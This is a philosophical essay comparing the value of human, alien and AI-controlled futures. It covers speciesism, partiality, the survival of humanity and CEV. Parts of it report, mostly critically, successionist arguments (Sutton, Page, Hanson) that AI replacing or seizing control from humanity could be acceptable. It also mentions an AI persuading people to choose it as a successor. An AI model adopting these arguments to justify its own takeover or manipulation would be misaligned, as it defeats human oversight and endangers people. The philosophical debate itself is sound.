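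Singer's answer to the question is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a wise judge could ever see no alternative to removing humanity, but if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required them to give way. As Grau points out, this does not answer Williams, who was asking whether someone who relies only on universal moral principles can find a moral reason to resist.

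There may be a reason to join the resistance that doesn't depend on special loyalty to humanity. Many people think that every person has a right not to be killed for the general good, and this right would protect humans and aliens from each other. So the removal story is a problem for those who think we should always bring about the best outcome, and much less of one for people who are impartial about whose good counts but accept limits on what anyone may do to others.

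Appeals to loyalty to humanity matter more when nobody's rights are at stake, as in Shiller's proposal that humans gradually and voluntarily make way for artificial beings. Anyone who still objects to that needs a reason other than rights, and attachment to humanity is an obvious candidate.

Williams also mentions the possibility that humans and aliens might be too different to live together even if they shared all the correct moral principles, and might do best to agree to keep their distance and not attack each other. This fits distant galaxies better than either collaboration or resistance. In that case, species loyalty would give humans a reason to protect their own way of life, but no obvious reason to want the aliens to have less.

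### Prejudice and arbitrary boundaries

Barnett's charge that a preference for human control is speciesist is an objection only if speciesism is a mistake. Singer argues that it is, because it resembles racism and sexism. Williams finds a structural difference between speciesism and these prejudices. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought that race or sex was enough of a reason, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support.

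Savulescu replies that this is an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never said that they had to work that way. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't answer Singer's charge. Williams himself allows that the difference doesn't rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

Williams also argues that a white man who thinks the only question about other people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, whereas for other animals this is the only question there could be. This is a real difference between racism and speciesism on Earth, but it disappears if the other species can speak for itself. His defence is therefore weakest in the case that matters for foreign-controlled resources, and he agrees that anyone who asked only how we should treat intelligent aliens would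 be seriously underestimating the problem.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan tries to separate speciesism from prejudice. He thinks that people are prejudiced if they accept a belief on evidence they would consider too weak for other beliefs of the same kind, as racists do with claims about intelligence. On this definition, someone who feels strongly that human interests count for more is not prejudiced if they also give some weight to moral intuitions on other subjects. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan has misconstrued both his argument and the principle of equal consideration of interests.

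*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* supports Kagan's conclusion in another way. Able, informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, and if they recognise one another as equals in these respects, they can't consistently call each other irrational, careless with evidence and ill-intentioned. The argument works only on a demanding definition of prejudice, because sincere and intelligent people can share a bias their whole society has taught them. An impartial critic of speciesism would suspect that it is such a bias.

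Savulescu's other main objection is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and neither matters morally. He expects that we wouldn't much mind discovering that half of the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, and concludes that species doesn't really matter to us. Grau thinks instead that we wouldn't mind because we would still think of them as human, in an everyday sense that is much older than genetics.

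Grau takes this point partly from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who thinks critics including Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams. One of her examples is that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no sentience, rationality or moral agency, so respect for those capacities can't easily explain why we don't. Grau considers the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing", and neither Grau nor Diamond is trying to excuse the mistreatment of animals.

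A thought experiment by Travis Timmerman points to the same conclusion. Anomaly is a baby born to human parents, but mutations in her DNA make her a member of a new species. She looks like any other baby and will have the mind of an average dog. Timmerman expects self-described speciesists to abandon their view when they see that it would give her a lower status. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, thinks they would instead insist that she is human.

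This reply answers the charge about chromosomes, but it changes what people are loyal to. If silicon neighbours and genetic oddities count as human, then a shared life, family or history seems to be what matters. Aliens in a distant galaxy would share none of that with us, even if they had human DNA, though aliens who moved in next door might come to share some of it.

### How much partiality a shared species can support

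Savulescu later helped to examine a more modest defence of humanity, as a form of partiality towards one's own. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine someone on a pier who can save either two people drowning on the left or one on the right. Many people think the rescuer may save the one on the right if he is the rescuer's brother. Merely being of the same race as the rescuer would not justify that choice. Defenders of partiality therefore have to explain why some attachments justify it, and they usually answer that the attachment must be valuable in itself.

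Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher whose doctorate Williams supervised, doubts that sharing a species justifies much partiality. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, he observes that closer and more important relationships allow more partiality. A parent has a much stronger reason to help their own child than a stranger's, but a person's reason to help a stranger from their own country is not much stronger than their reason to help a foreigner. He counts shared species, like shared race, among the weakest grounds for partiality.

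McMahan adds that special relationships strengthen our reasons to help people far more than our reasons not to harm them. I may rescue my own child before yours, but it is no less wrong for me to kill yours. If the same holds between species, partiality might allow humans to settle an empty galaxy that aliens also wanted, but it would give them hardly any extra justification for taking an inhabited one.

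Some defenders of speciesism accept that other species could be our moral equals. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that we are bound to other humans simply because they belong to our species. But it also argues that we would have to recognise the moral equality of any species whose members could make agreements with us and claims on us, which intelligent aliens could easily do.

### Persons and beings that could have been persons

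Kagan doubts that most people are speciesists. According to a report of one of his lectures, *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he used Superman as an example. Superman belongs to another species, and nobody thinks he matters less for it. Kagan concludes that most of us are "personists", who give a higher status to persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

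Giving special weight only to persons leaves out some humans, such as people with severe cognitive impairments, whom most of us also want to rank above animals with similar minds. Kagan therefore proposes "modal personism". Modal persons are beings that are not persons and cannot become persons, but could have been if their early development had gone differently. Kagan gives them a higher status than other non-persons with comparable minds, although he is not confident that the view can be defended.

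McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects to where this category's boundary falls. An infant born without most of its brain qualifies because it could have become a person but no longer can, while a healthy newborn doesn't qualify because it still can. It seems absurd to rank the healthy infant lower. Kagan could widen the category to include potential persons. But if scientists learned to insert genes that gradually grew a dog's brain until the dog became a person, dogs would then qualify too. For a technologically advanced alien civilization, the wider category might cover most of the animals on its planets.

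Wherever its exact boundary lies, the view treats intelligent aliens and humans alike. Self-conscious, rational aliens are persons, and severely impaired aliens count for the same reason that severely impaired humans do. Only the aliens' animals might count for less. In later work, Kagan treats moral status as a matter of degree and considers multiplying a being's welfare by its status. Suppose that an alien galaxy and a human galaxy contain equal amounts of welfare. All the welfare in the human galaxy belongs to persons, who have a status of 1. In the alien galaxy, half belongs to persons and half to grazing animals with a status of 0.2. Then *r* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A human galaxy with the same mix would also be worth 0.6, because the discount depends on the animals' lower status and not on whether the galaxy is alien.

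Kagan also lets status rise with a being's capacity for welfare and for agency, and the scale need not stop at the human level. If aliens had a status of 1.5, an equally happy alien galaxy would be worth more than a human one. Savulescu, who also thinks status comes in degrees, accepts that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line. People who appeal to personhood to protect humanity's special place may therefore end up with a view that favours humans less than Singer's, which gives equal interests equal weight.

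### Humanity as something worth keeping

One can also care about humanity's survival without giving any individual human extra weight. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why extinction would be so terrible, given that billions of people will die anyway if humanity continues. One answer is that extinction would prevent a vast number of flourishing lives, a loss that aliens could make up for. Another is that humanity is itself valuable and we have reason to conserve it, which aliens couldn't do by living happily in our place.

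The philosopher Johann Frick (2017) develops the second answer in *On the survival of humanity*. He considers the idea that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. He contrasts this with the view that we should maximise the number of happy lives. One reason to look beyond that view is the intuition that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. People who hold this intuition can't explain why extinction is bad by counting the lives that would never begin.

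The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a related reason to keep what we have. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid. We might rightly refuse to demolish it even if that were the only way to build a finer one, because it has a value that the replacement couldn't have. A family may keep a worn dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen applies both ideas to humans, who have a value of their own and are also, as he puts it, "us". He allows that a sufficiently better replacement can outweigh these reasons, though there would still be a loss to regret. Pugh and colleagues suspect that this attitude may be just status quo bias.

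The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what gives our own lives meaning. In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks us to imagine that we will live out a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our death. In another version, everyone becomes infertile and humanity dies out. Scheffler thinks many people in these situations would lose confidence in the point of much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer. If he is right, we depend on people we will never meet to make our activities worthwhile, and a happy alien civilization in another galaxy would do little to replace them unless it took up some of our projects.

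It isn't obvious what has to survive. *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people, if pressed, would not equate humanity with all living humans. They seem to think of it more like a corporate body that is distinct from its members. In that case, humanity might be lost if the aliens kept a few thousand humans in comfort but those humans had forgotten every human language, art and institution.

The argument from final value may also apply to aliens. If humanity is worth conserving because it has produced science, music and friendship, then an alien civilization with comparable achievements is worth conserving too. Humans could justify giving humanity extra weight only if part of its value lies in its being ours, and aliens could then justify giving their own civilization extra weight for the same reason.

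### A multiplier or a fixed bonus

Special weight for humanity can take two mathematical forms, which imply very different values for resources controlled by aliens. To compare them, suppose that humans and aliens would get the same amount of happiness from a galaxy.

In the multiplier form, each unit of human welfare counts for more than a unit of alien welfare. If it counts ten times as much, an alien galaxy is worth a tenth of a human one, and this ratio is the same for a billion galaxies as for one.

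In the fixed-bonus form, human and alien welfare count equally, but there is an additional value *B* if humanity survives. If humans control *N* galaxies, the total is *N* + *B*. If humanity has died out and aliens control the same galaxies, the total is *N*. The overall ratio is therefore

*r* = *N* ÷ (*N* + *B*).

With a bonus worth 1,000 galaxies, the ratios are as follows.

| Galaxies at stake | *r*, tenfold multiplier | *r*, fixed bonus |
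|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 111 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.999999 |

Relative to human civilizations, alien ones count for less under the bonus form than under the multiplier form when fewer than about 111 galaxies are at stake, and for more above that number. If aliens replaced humans throughout a billion galaxies, the loss would be equivalent to 900 million human galaxies under the multiplier form, but only 1,000 under the bonus form.

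The right-hand column assumes that humanity dies out when the aliens take over. If humanity survives either way, the bonus is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. One more galaxy is then worth the same under alien control as under human control, so its marginal *r* is 1. On this view, if humans kept a single planet, it would be no worse for aliens to settle everything else than for humans to do so.

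The burning building case seems to support a multiplier on the value of each human life, because the rescuers are responding to individual humans and not to the fate of the species. If they would save one human over nine aliens but not over eleven, a factor of about ten fits their choices. But none of the arguments in the debate establishes a factor that large. Grau says only that being human can matter, and leaves open when and by how much. If McMahan is right that a shared species is a weak relationship, the factor should be close to 1.

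Reasons for rescuing people also don't easily extend to settling galaxies, because the humans in the burning building already exist, whereas those who might fill a distant galaxy will exist only if we decide to settle it. Parents have strong reasons to favour the children they have, but few people think this gives them a reason to have ten more so that a neighbour's family will make up less of the village. Some people do care about having many descendants, and they could reasonably give future humans some extra weight. But giving tenfold weight to every human who might ever live needs an argument other than loyalty to fellow humans.

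The arguments about survival fit the bonus form much better. Williams's resisters want humanity to continue and to remain recognisably itself, which doesn't require it to control all of space. Scheffler's cancer researcher needs successors, but they don't have to fill a billion galaxies. Cohen's reason to keep the Great Pyramid is not a reason to build more pyramids. The bonus could grow somewhat with size, since a larger civilization might be safer or might develop in more varied ways. But it would amount to a multiplier only if it kept growing in proportion to the number of galaxies, and these arguments give no reason to think it does.

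None of the arguments determines how large the bonus should be, and the figure of 1,000 galaxies is invented. If the bonus were worth a trillion galaxies instead, the overall ratio for a billion galaxies would fall from 0.999999 to about 0.001. People who disagree this much about the value of humanity's survival can still agree on the value of one more alien galaxy, as long as humanity survives either way.

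## Views that favour human-descended minds and chosen successors

If humanity's survival matters, we need to decide what counts as survival. In a million years our descendants may not look or think like us or care about the same things, and some of them may be software. Many people who would hate to lose a galaxy to aliens would happily leave it to such descendants. Some would also leave it to AI systems because humans made them.

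### What could matter about descent

We might favour successors because they carry our genes, inherit our culture, or value and enjoy similar things to us, or because we knowingly chose them. Children usually qualify on several of these grounds at once, so their parents rarely have to say which ones count. Three imaginary successors show how the grounds differ: biological descendants in the far future whose values would repel us, humans who have uploaded their minds into software and still think and feel as before, and an AI that seized control from its makers.

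| Ground | Remote descendants with alien values | Uploaded humans | AI that seized control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | Yes | No, once they are software | No |
| Inherited culture | Faintly | Yes | At first, if it learned from human writing |
| Resemblance | No | Yes, at least at first | Unknown |
| Knowing choice | Mostly not | Yes, if they chose freely | No |

Defining descendants by their genes gives strange results. It would exclude a woman's uploaded mind that still remembered her children, but include a biological descendant who found everything about her disgusting. A person's genetic contribution also halves with each generation, so unless lines of descent meet again, it is about 0.1% after ten generations. After 33 generations, or roughly 900 years, the expected contribution is less than one of the roughly six billion letters of DNA in a human cell. Over cosmic periods, then,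 only the species has a significant genetic lineage. *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* rejects the argument that humans have stronger reasons to help humans because kinship matters morally and all humans are more closely related to each other than to any other animal. Ordinary family life gives some support for rejecting it, since parents love adopted children and few people feel anything for a sixth cousin.

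Inherited culture is a better criterion for uploaded humans, but it may be too broad. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a 2025 symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But a mind can inherit a culture and know it well without caring about anything in it.

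Resemblance avoids this problem because it depends on what the successor values. It also does not require descent, so aliens who happened to share our values would qualify as fully as our grandchildren.

The requirement that humans knowingly choose their successors explains why an AI takeover would be wrong even if the AI turned out to be wise. But choosing knowingly can't make the result good, since a deluded generation could knowingly hand the universe to a paperclip maximizer. It is also unclear whose choice counts when a few companies build the AI and everyone else has to live with it. Choice therefore matters mainly to the question of who may decide, which the value ratio doesn't measure.

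### AI as offspring

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the phrase "mind children" for future machines, which he considered our offspring and described as "ourselves in more potent form". Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a critical survey of such views, quotes this line. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as saying that we guide and teach our children rather than control them like machines, and that AI will be no different.

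In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that AI will succeed us. He reasons that no single authority runs the world or could get everyone to agree on a course, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He adds that we can choose whether to regard these beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers.

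Even if all four steps are right, they support only a forecast, which doesn't settle whether we should welcome the outcome. Sutton addresses that question more directly in a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* He imagines AI systems taking over and killing everyone, and asks, "is it so bad?" Humans succeeded earlier forms of life, he says, and it is arrogant to think that our form should last forever. This is a reasonable objection to the view that humans should stay as they are forever, but it has much less force against people who object to being killed.

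Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page had the best-known quarrel on the subject at Musk's birthday celebration in 2015. According to the New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page said that humans would eventually merge with AI, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", and in the version that opens Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

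Page's picture depends on whether "best" means best at winning or most worth having around. Self-copying probes with no inner life could be the best at winning, and competition doesn't guarantee that the minds most worth having around will win. Musk may not have needed the label he accepted, because someone can want the people around them to stay alive without holding any view about the worth of digital minds.

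### Hanson on partiality towards descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, has developed the idea of AI offspring furthest. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants" rather than rival aliens. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in us codes for our behaviour and that of our descendants, and thinks most of this has been in culture for at least ten thousand years. We are now giving AI systems tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and he expects them to pass these tendencies on to the systems they build.

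Hanson thinks evolution gave us two instincts, a fear of strange and powerful rivals and an indulgence towards descendants, even strange ones. In his view, people who fear AI are applying the first instinct when they should apply the second. He compares them to someone who wants to stop anyone leaving Earth because space settlers would one day outnumber the people who stayed behind. He says it may make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but until then the settlers are just some of our descendants.

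In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means the word literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar later things it causes, if they tend to cause more of the same. By that definition, a pebble you kick has descendants when it knocks other pebbles along, and so does a novel that inspires other novels. These lineages mostly die out or depend on us. Hanson says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to spread widely.

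*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, criticizes Hanson for not distinguishing cultural from genetic inheritance. A commenter on Hanson's own post makes a better objection, which is that many people care about having biological descendants because instinct and tradition have taught them to, and calling AIs descendants doesn't make people care about them in the same way. Hanson's remark that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring our own generation has the same weakness, because selection can explain our preferences but doesn't determine what they should be. For example, a man who fathers a thousand children through a sperm bank is successful in evolutionary terms, but other people don't have to want the same.

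Hanson's criteria also count against an AI that seized control. If it killed everyone, it would have done as much harm as possible to our other descendants, and by the time it acted it would be a rival alongside us. His argument supports building AI much more strongly than it supports accepting a takeover.

He replies that human descendants may be no better. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he points out that future humans will also change their values and displace their elders, perhaps violently, and asks why we should worry more when AI does it. He attributes much of the extra worry to partiality for "our" end of a scale from humans to machines. In *AI is Acceleration* he argues that descendants have always changed their priorities and eventually won most conflicts with living ancestors, so stopping AI from doing the same would require unprecedented power over descendants.

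Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs this argument and points out that greater fear of AI is mere partiality only if AI systems are no more likely than future humans to murder everyone, or to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Most of the people Hanson is criticising deny that premise. A commenter on *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suspects that Hanson imagines minds with their own values and styles of thought, while his opponents imagine something closer to automated factories still making self-driving cars after all humans are gone.

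### Replies to the successionists

*Alignment and succession* credits the researcher Andrew Critch with the term "successionism" for the view that AI should replace us. The essay distinguishes control successionism, the view that humans should no longer steer the future, from experiential successionism, the view that the universe could be as good or better if only AI systems were left to experience it. One can accept either without the other. Humans living happily under AI rule would satisfy the first, and a human council presiding over trillions of happy digital minds would come close to the second.

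Alexander is willing to consider replacement, but he asks whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals or more like a hive, and whether they would have anything resembling art, philosophy or curiosity. Even if the answers are all favourable, he still feels some resistance to being replaced. His questions concern the successors' character, and aliens could pass or fail the same test, so human origin matters little to it. His remaining resistance looks more like the loyalty that Williams defended.

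Kulveit is mainly concerned with why successionism spreads. People who build AI know the arguments that it could end badly, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. This conflict helps create a strong demand for a story in which replacement is good, as do grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, a wish to be on the winning side and a long habit of equating technology with progress. Kulveit thinks existing ideas, such as "AIs are our children", will combine to supply that story.

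Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* point out that successionism could still be correct even if this is entirely true. One critic calls it bad form to psychologize opponents before answering them, and notes that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI. Kulveit replies that almost no philosophers endorse these forms of successionism, and that competent ones who look at the reasons find clear mistakes. Shiller is at least a partial exception, but he defended only voluntary replacement by conscious beings with excellent lives.

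Kulveit does offer some direct arguments in an appendix. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some future handover might be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the default handover would be good. He also argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before anyone makes such a decision. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks replacement would probably come about by force or trickery. Finally, he points out that chatbots have already persuaded some people to campaign for chatbot rights, without making comparable progress in moral philosophy. This last argument is a problem for anyone who relies on humans knowingly choosing their successors, because an AI that is good at persuasion could get itself chosen.

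### Children, corporations and good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position between the two camps in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He wrote that many people think we should welcome whatever our AI descendants decide to do with the future. These people agree that a paperclip maximizer would be bad but don't expect anyone to build one. Christiano thinks they are comparing AI with the children we raise, and that comparing it with the corporations we create would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing something like profit, which might be valuable in itself, but not obviously. He considers neither comparison remotely accurate and offers the second mainly to make the first less persuasive.

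In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suggests that pessimism about unaligned AI often comes from a stereotype, the paperclip maximizer, and cites his own Twitter poll as evidence that this image is influential. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he says he is happy to give unaligned AI systems some control of the future, just as he would be with human children who didn't share his exact values. But we can be relaxed about children partly because nearly all of them grow up with recognizably human feelings, and whether AI systems would have such feelings is the point in dispute.

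Christiano also separates two properties that sympathetic people tend to conflate. An AI may be a moral patient, which we ought not to mistreat, and it may have preferences we would be glad to see fulfilled on a cosmic scale. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* compares the first property with the moral standing of animals. We owe elephants decent treatment, but that is no reason to let them decide what happens to other galaxies. Christiano thinks the second property matters far more for the long-run future. He worries that companies will learn to build AI systems that seem sympathetic, so that an automated PepsiCo could appear more human than humans do and anyone who doubted it would look like a monster. He also acknowledges the opposite danger, that humans will treat creatures who deserve their sympathy terribly.

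He calls an AI a good successor if we should prefer handing it the world to taking a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction leaves the resources unused, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs an *r* above 0.9. If aliens would make good use of the resources after our extinction, the gamble is worth more and *r* must be higher still.

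Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, and said that more thought might move this to 0% or to over 90%. His guess corresponds to an average *r* of roughly 0.25, well short of his own standard. If it is right, most unaligned AI systems would be poor successors, even if some were good. He recommends building aligned AI in any case, because it leaves us free to think longer and hand over later.

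### A simulated civilization

To show that some unaligned AI would be a good successor, Christiano described a deliberately implausible way to make one.

1. Run a simulation of Earth, restarting it as needed, until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilization.
2. When that civilization is slightly less mature than ours, show its members the real world.
3. Give them control of it.

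The simulated people would be aliens running on our computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed. That would make them safer than we are from ecological disaster and less likely to fall behind any AI they built. Although nobody would have designed them to do what we want, it is hard to see why we should expect less of them than of ourselves if they came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we did. Christiano has a weak intuition that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than ours, wouldn't change the simulated people's moral value much.

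If every civilization did this instead of gambling on its own AI, each would give up its home and receive one in somebody else's simulation, and all of them would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would accept a new home and keep the old one. Christiano therefore proposes testing the simulated people first and releasing them only if they would do the same for others. If one civilization in ten passed, the search would take about ten times the resources. We also have a selfish reason to take part, since we might ourselves be inside a simulation, being evaluated for kindness. Possible cooperation with distant civilizations is thus a further reason for generosity, apart from how much we value their lives.

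Readers raised several objections in the comments.

- **Predicting strangers.** A perfect simulation of a civilization that is itself simulating others would need more computing power than that civilization has, so control could only pass to ever smaller civilizations. The testers would have to predict behaviour they couldn't simulate, which one commenter thought might be about as hard as aligning AI. Christiano answered that anyone able to rerun evolution could probe the aliens' choices under many conditions, and could even recruit some of them to explain the rest.
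- **Counting kindness twice.** Someone who already values alien lives and then adds a strategic reason for kindness may end up too generous. Christiano agreed that the strategic reason partly explains away the moral intuition, though he would accept some of the double counting.
- **Alignment under another name.** If we trust the simulated people because they resemble us, then perhaps a good unaligned AI is just an aligned one that nobody designed. Another reader pointed out that Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. The simulated people aren't trying to do that, so the question of when such minds are good successors remains.
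- **Suffering.** An AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of worker minds that feel pain, if pain turned out to be a useful way to control them.
- **Aliens.** If valuable alien life could arise in the region an AI would take over, then a worthless expanding AI would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only us.

One reader thought even paperclip maximizers were "not really that bad", since humanity would at least have left a mark on the universe, and distant human descendants might have equally ridiculous values. Christiano replied that if paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding them would still be nearly as important. Another reader suggested studying consciousness instead, to find out which futures contain good experiences. Christiano thought the AI's preferences mattered more, because a mind that doesn't want good experiences to exist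 is unlikely to produce many by accident.

The objection about resemblance is the strongest of these, although it is a bigger problem for successionism than for Christiano's view. His simulated people are made by us but inherit none of our genes or culture. If they are good successors, it is because a process like the one that made us also made them. A large language model has nearly the opposite history, since it inherits a great deal of our culture but was made by a process very little like the one that made us.

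### Loyalty to people who exist

Barnett challenges the idea that loyalty to humanity extends into the far future. In debate over his posts, he distinguished living humans from the human species, which includes everyone who might ever descend from them, and said he felt much more loyalty to the first group. His essay *The standard case for delaying AI* describes the species as an "abstract genetic category" that outlives each of its members. When a critic asked why he didn't side with the coalition he belonged to, Barnett answered that he gains nothing by allying himself with unborn descendants, and that if coalitions can include future beings, future AI systems would make stronger allies.

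The point about allies is the weaker part, because powerful allies are useful only if they reciprocate, and an AI has no obvious reason to reward people for sentiments they held before it existed. Barnett himself puts little weight on it, since he regards morality mostly as an expression of his preferences rather than a bargain.

The distinction between the two groups is more persuasive, but existing people have wishes about what happens after they die. A commenter under *Thought experiment* notes that a preference utilitarian who counts only the preferences of particular people cannot object if those people want human descendants instead of AI ones. If Kulveit is right that most people want this, loyalty to the living gives us a reason to protect the species. How far that reason extends depends on what they want. Someone who hopes that her great-grandchildren will be happy needs them to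 have a safe home, which a solar system would provide. Such wishes support something like the fixed bonus for humanity's survival, but they give little reason to claim a billion galaxies.

Membership of the first group also keeps changing. A child born next year isn't in it today, but in ten years it would be bizarre to have no loyalty to that child. If loyalty goes to whoever exists at the time, it will extend to each new generation and could last as long as the species does. But by the same rule, it would extend to any AI systems that exist by then and are moral patients. Barnett's argument therefore weakens the special claim of genetic descendants, even if it doesn't remove it.

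Some people feel no special attachment to human descendants. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* is no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AI, and expects neither to share the commenter's present values. When another reader asked whether they would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, the commenter said they didn't plan to have children, but added that current robots are not generally superior to babies.

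### When descent and shared values come apart

An AI made by humans may resemble us less than an alien does. Aliens that evolved would probably have had bodies to protect, and perhaps young to raise and companions to rely on, and those pressures could produce something like pain, affection or fairness. AI training rewards performance and needn't produce any of these traits. Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI. But Barnett expects AI systems that learn from human data to share most of our social and moral concepts, and Hanson predicts that our AI descendants will differ from alien AIs as much as we differ from the aliens those AIs descend from. Both may be right about what gets passed on, but a mind can understand trust and fairness without caring about them, as a confidence trickster does.

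Human control may not preserve our values either. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods, so handing over to AI systems that pursue the good is not distinctively bad for leading to an unfamiliar outcome. This affects the denominator of the value ratio. Suppose that a unit of resources is worth 1 if its users have values like ours, 0.4 if aliens control it, 0.2 if human descendants with unrecognizable values do, and 0.1 if a misaligned AI does. Suppose also that human control has a 60% chance of ending with those unrecognizable descendants. For a judge who cares only about resemblance to our values, human control is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Other judges might count some or all descendants in full, whatever their values.

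| What the judge counts in full | Value of human control | *r*, aliens | *r*, misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only successors who resemble us | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| All biological descendants | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All descendants, including AI | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The judge in the last row wouldn't describe the AI's resources as foreign-controlled. For the judge in the first row, the 60% chance of losing our values under human control nearly doubles the relative value of aliens, from 0.4 to 0.77. The 60% is invented, and people who kept control could try to lower it by slowing or guiding the changes in their values. If they reduced it to 10%, human control would be worth 0.92 and the ratio for aliens would fall to 0.43.

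## Views that judge by one's own values after reflection

The fourth family of views judges successors by whether they share our reflective values, the ones we would endorse after learning more and thinking longer. Our present values are a poor standard because people get facts wrong and moral opinion changes. An American of 1800, for example, would have found much of the America of 2000 horrifying.

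People who hold this view mostly think that no standard of value exists outside all minds, so any ranking of civilizations has to come from some mind's values, and we have only our own to work with. But someone who reflects carefully may find that they care about alien lives for their own sake and would be glad to see a galaxy full of aliens, in which case *r* could be close to 1 or above it. The view rules out only the possibility that an alien civilization has some value that this person would never recognise, however long and well they thought about it.

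### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known account of such reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He offered the idea as a goal for a superintelligent AI, though some people also use the term as shorthand for what is good. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

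Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. It is what we would want under four conditions.

- We "knew more". This corrects mistakes of fact, like Fred's.
- We "thought faster". Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way and prefer it.
- We "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
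- We "had grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so the AI should predict how they would develop in company and not in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the process to forbid things much more readily than it promotes them. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, this would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. He treated these rules as provisional, but if they survived, a CEV would need less agreement to protect an existing alien civilization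 than to give it new galaxies. If humanity turned out to have no coherent wishes, the AI should stop rather than force an answer.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a simple example of partial agreement: nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips. They could still disagree about how distant galaxies should be used.

CEV leaves open whether there are moral truths. If some argument would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated humans would find and accept it. Yudkowsky thought such an argument unlikely to exist, but he designed the proposal to allow for it. CEV would miss only moral truths that no amount of human reflection could reach.

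Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that human values are the ones to extrapolate. Aliens, animals and AI systems influence the result only as far as extrapolated humans care about them. For example, he leaves it to the extrapolated majority to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

### The fragility of value

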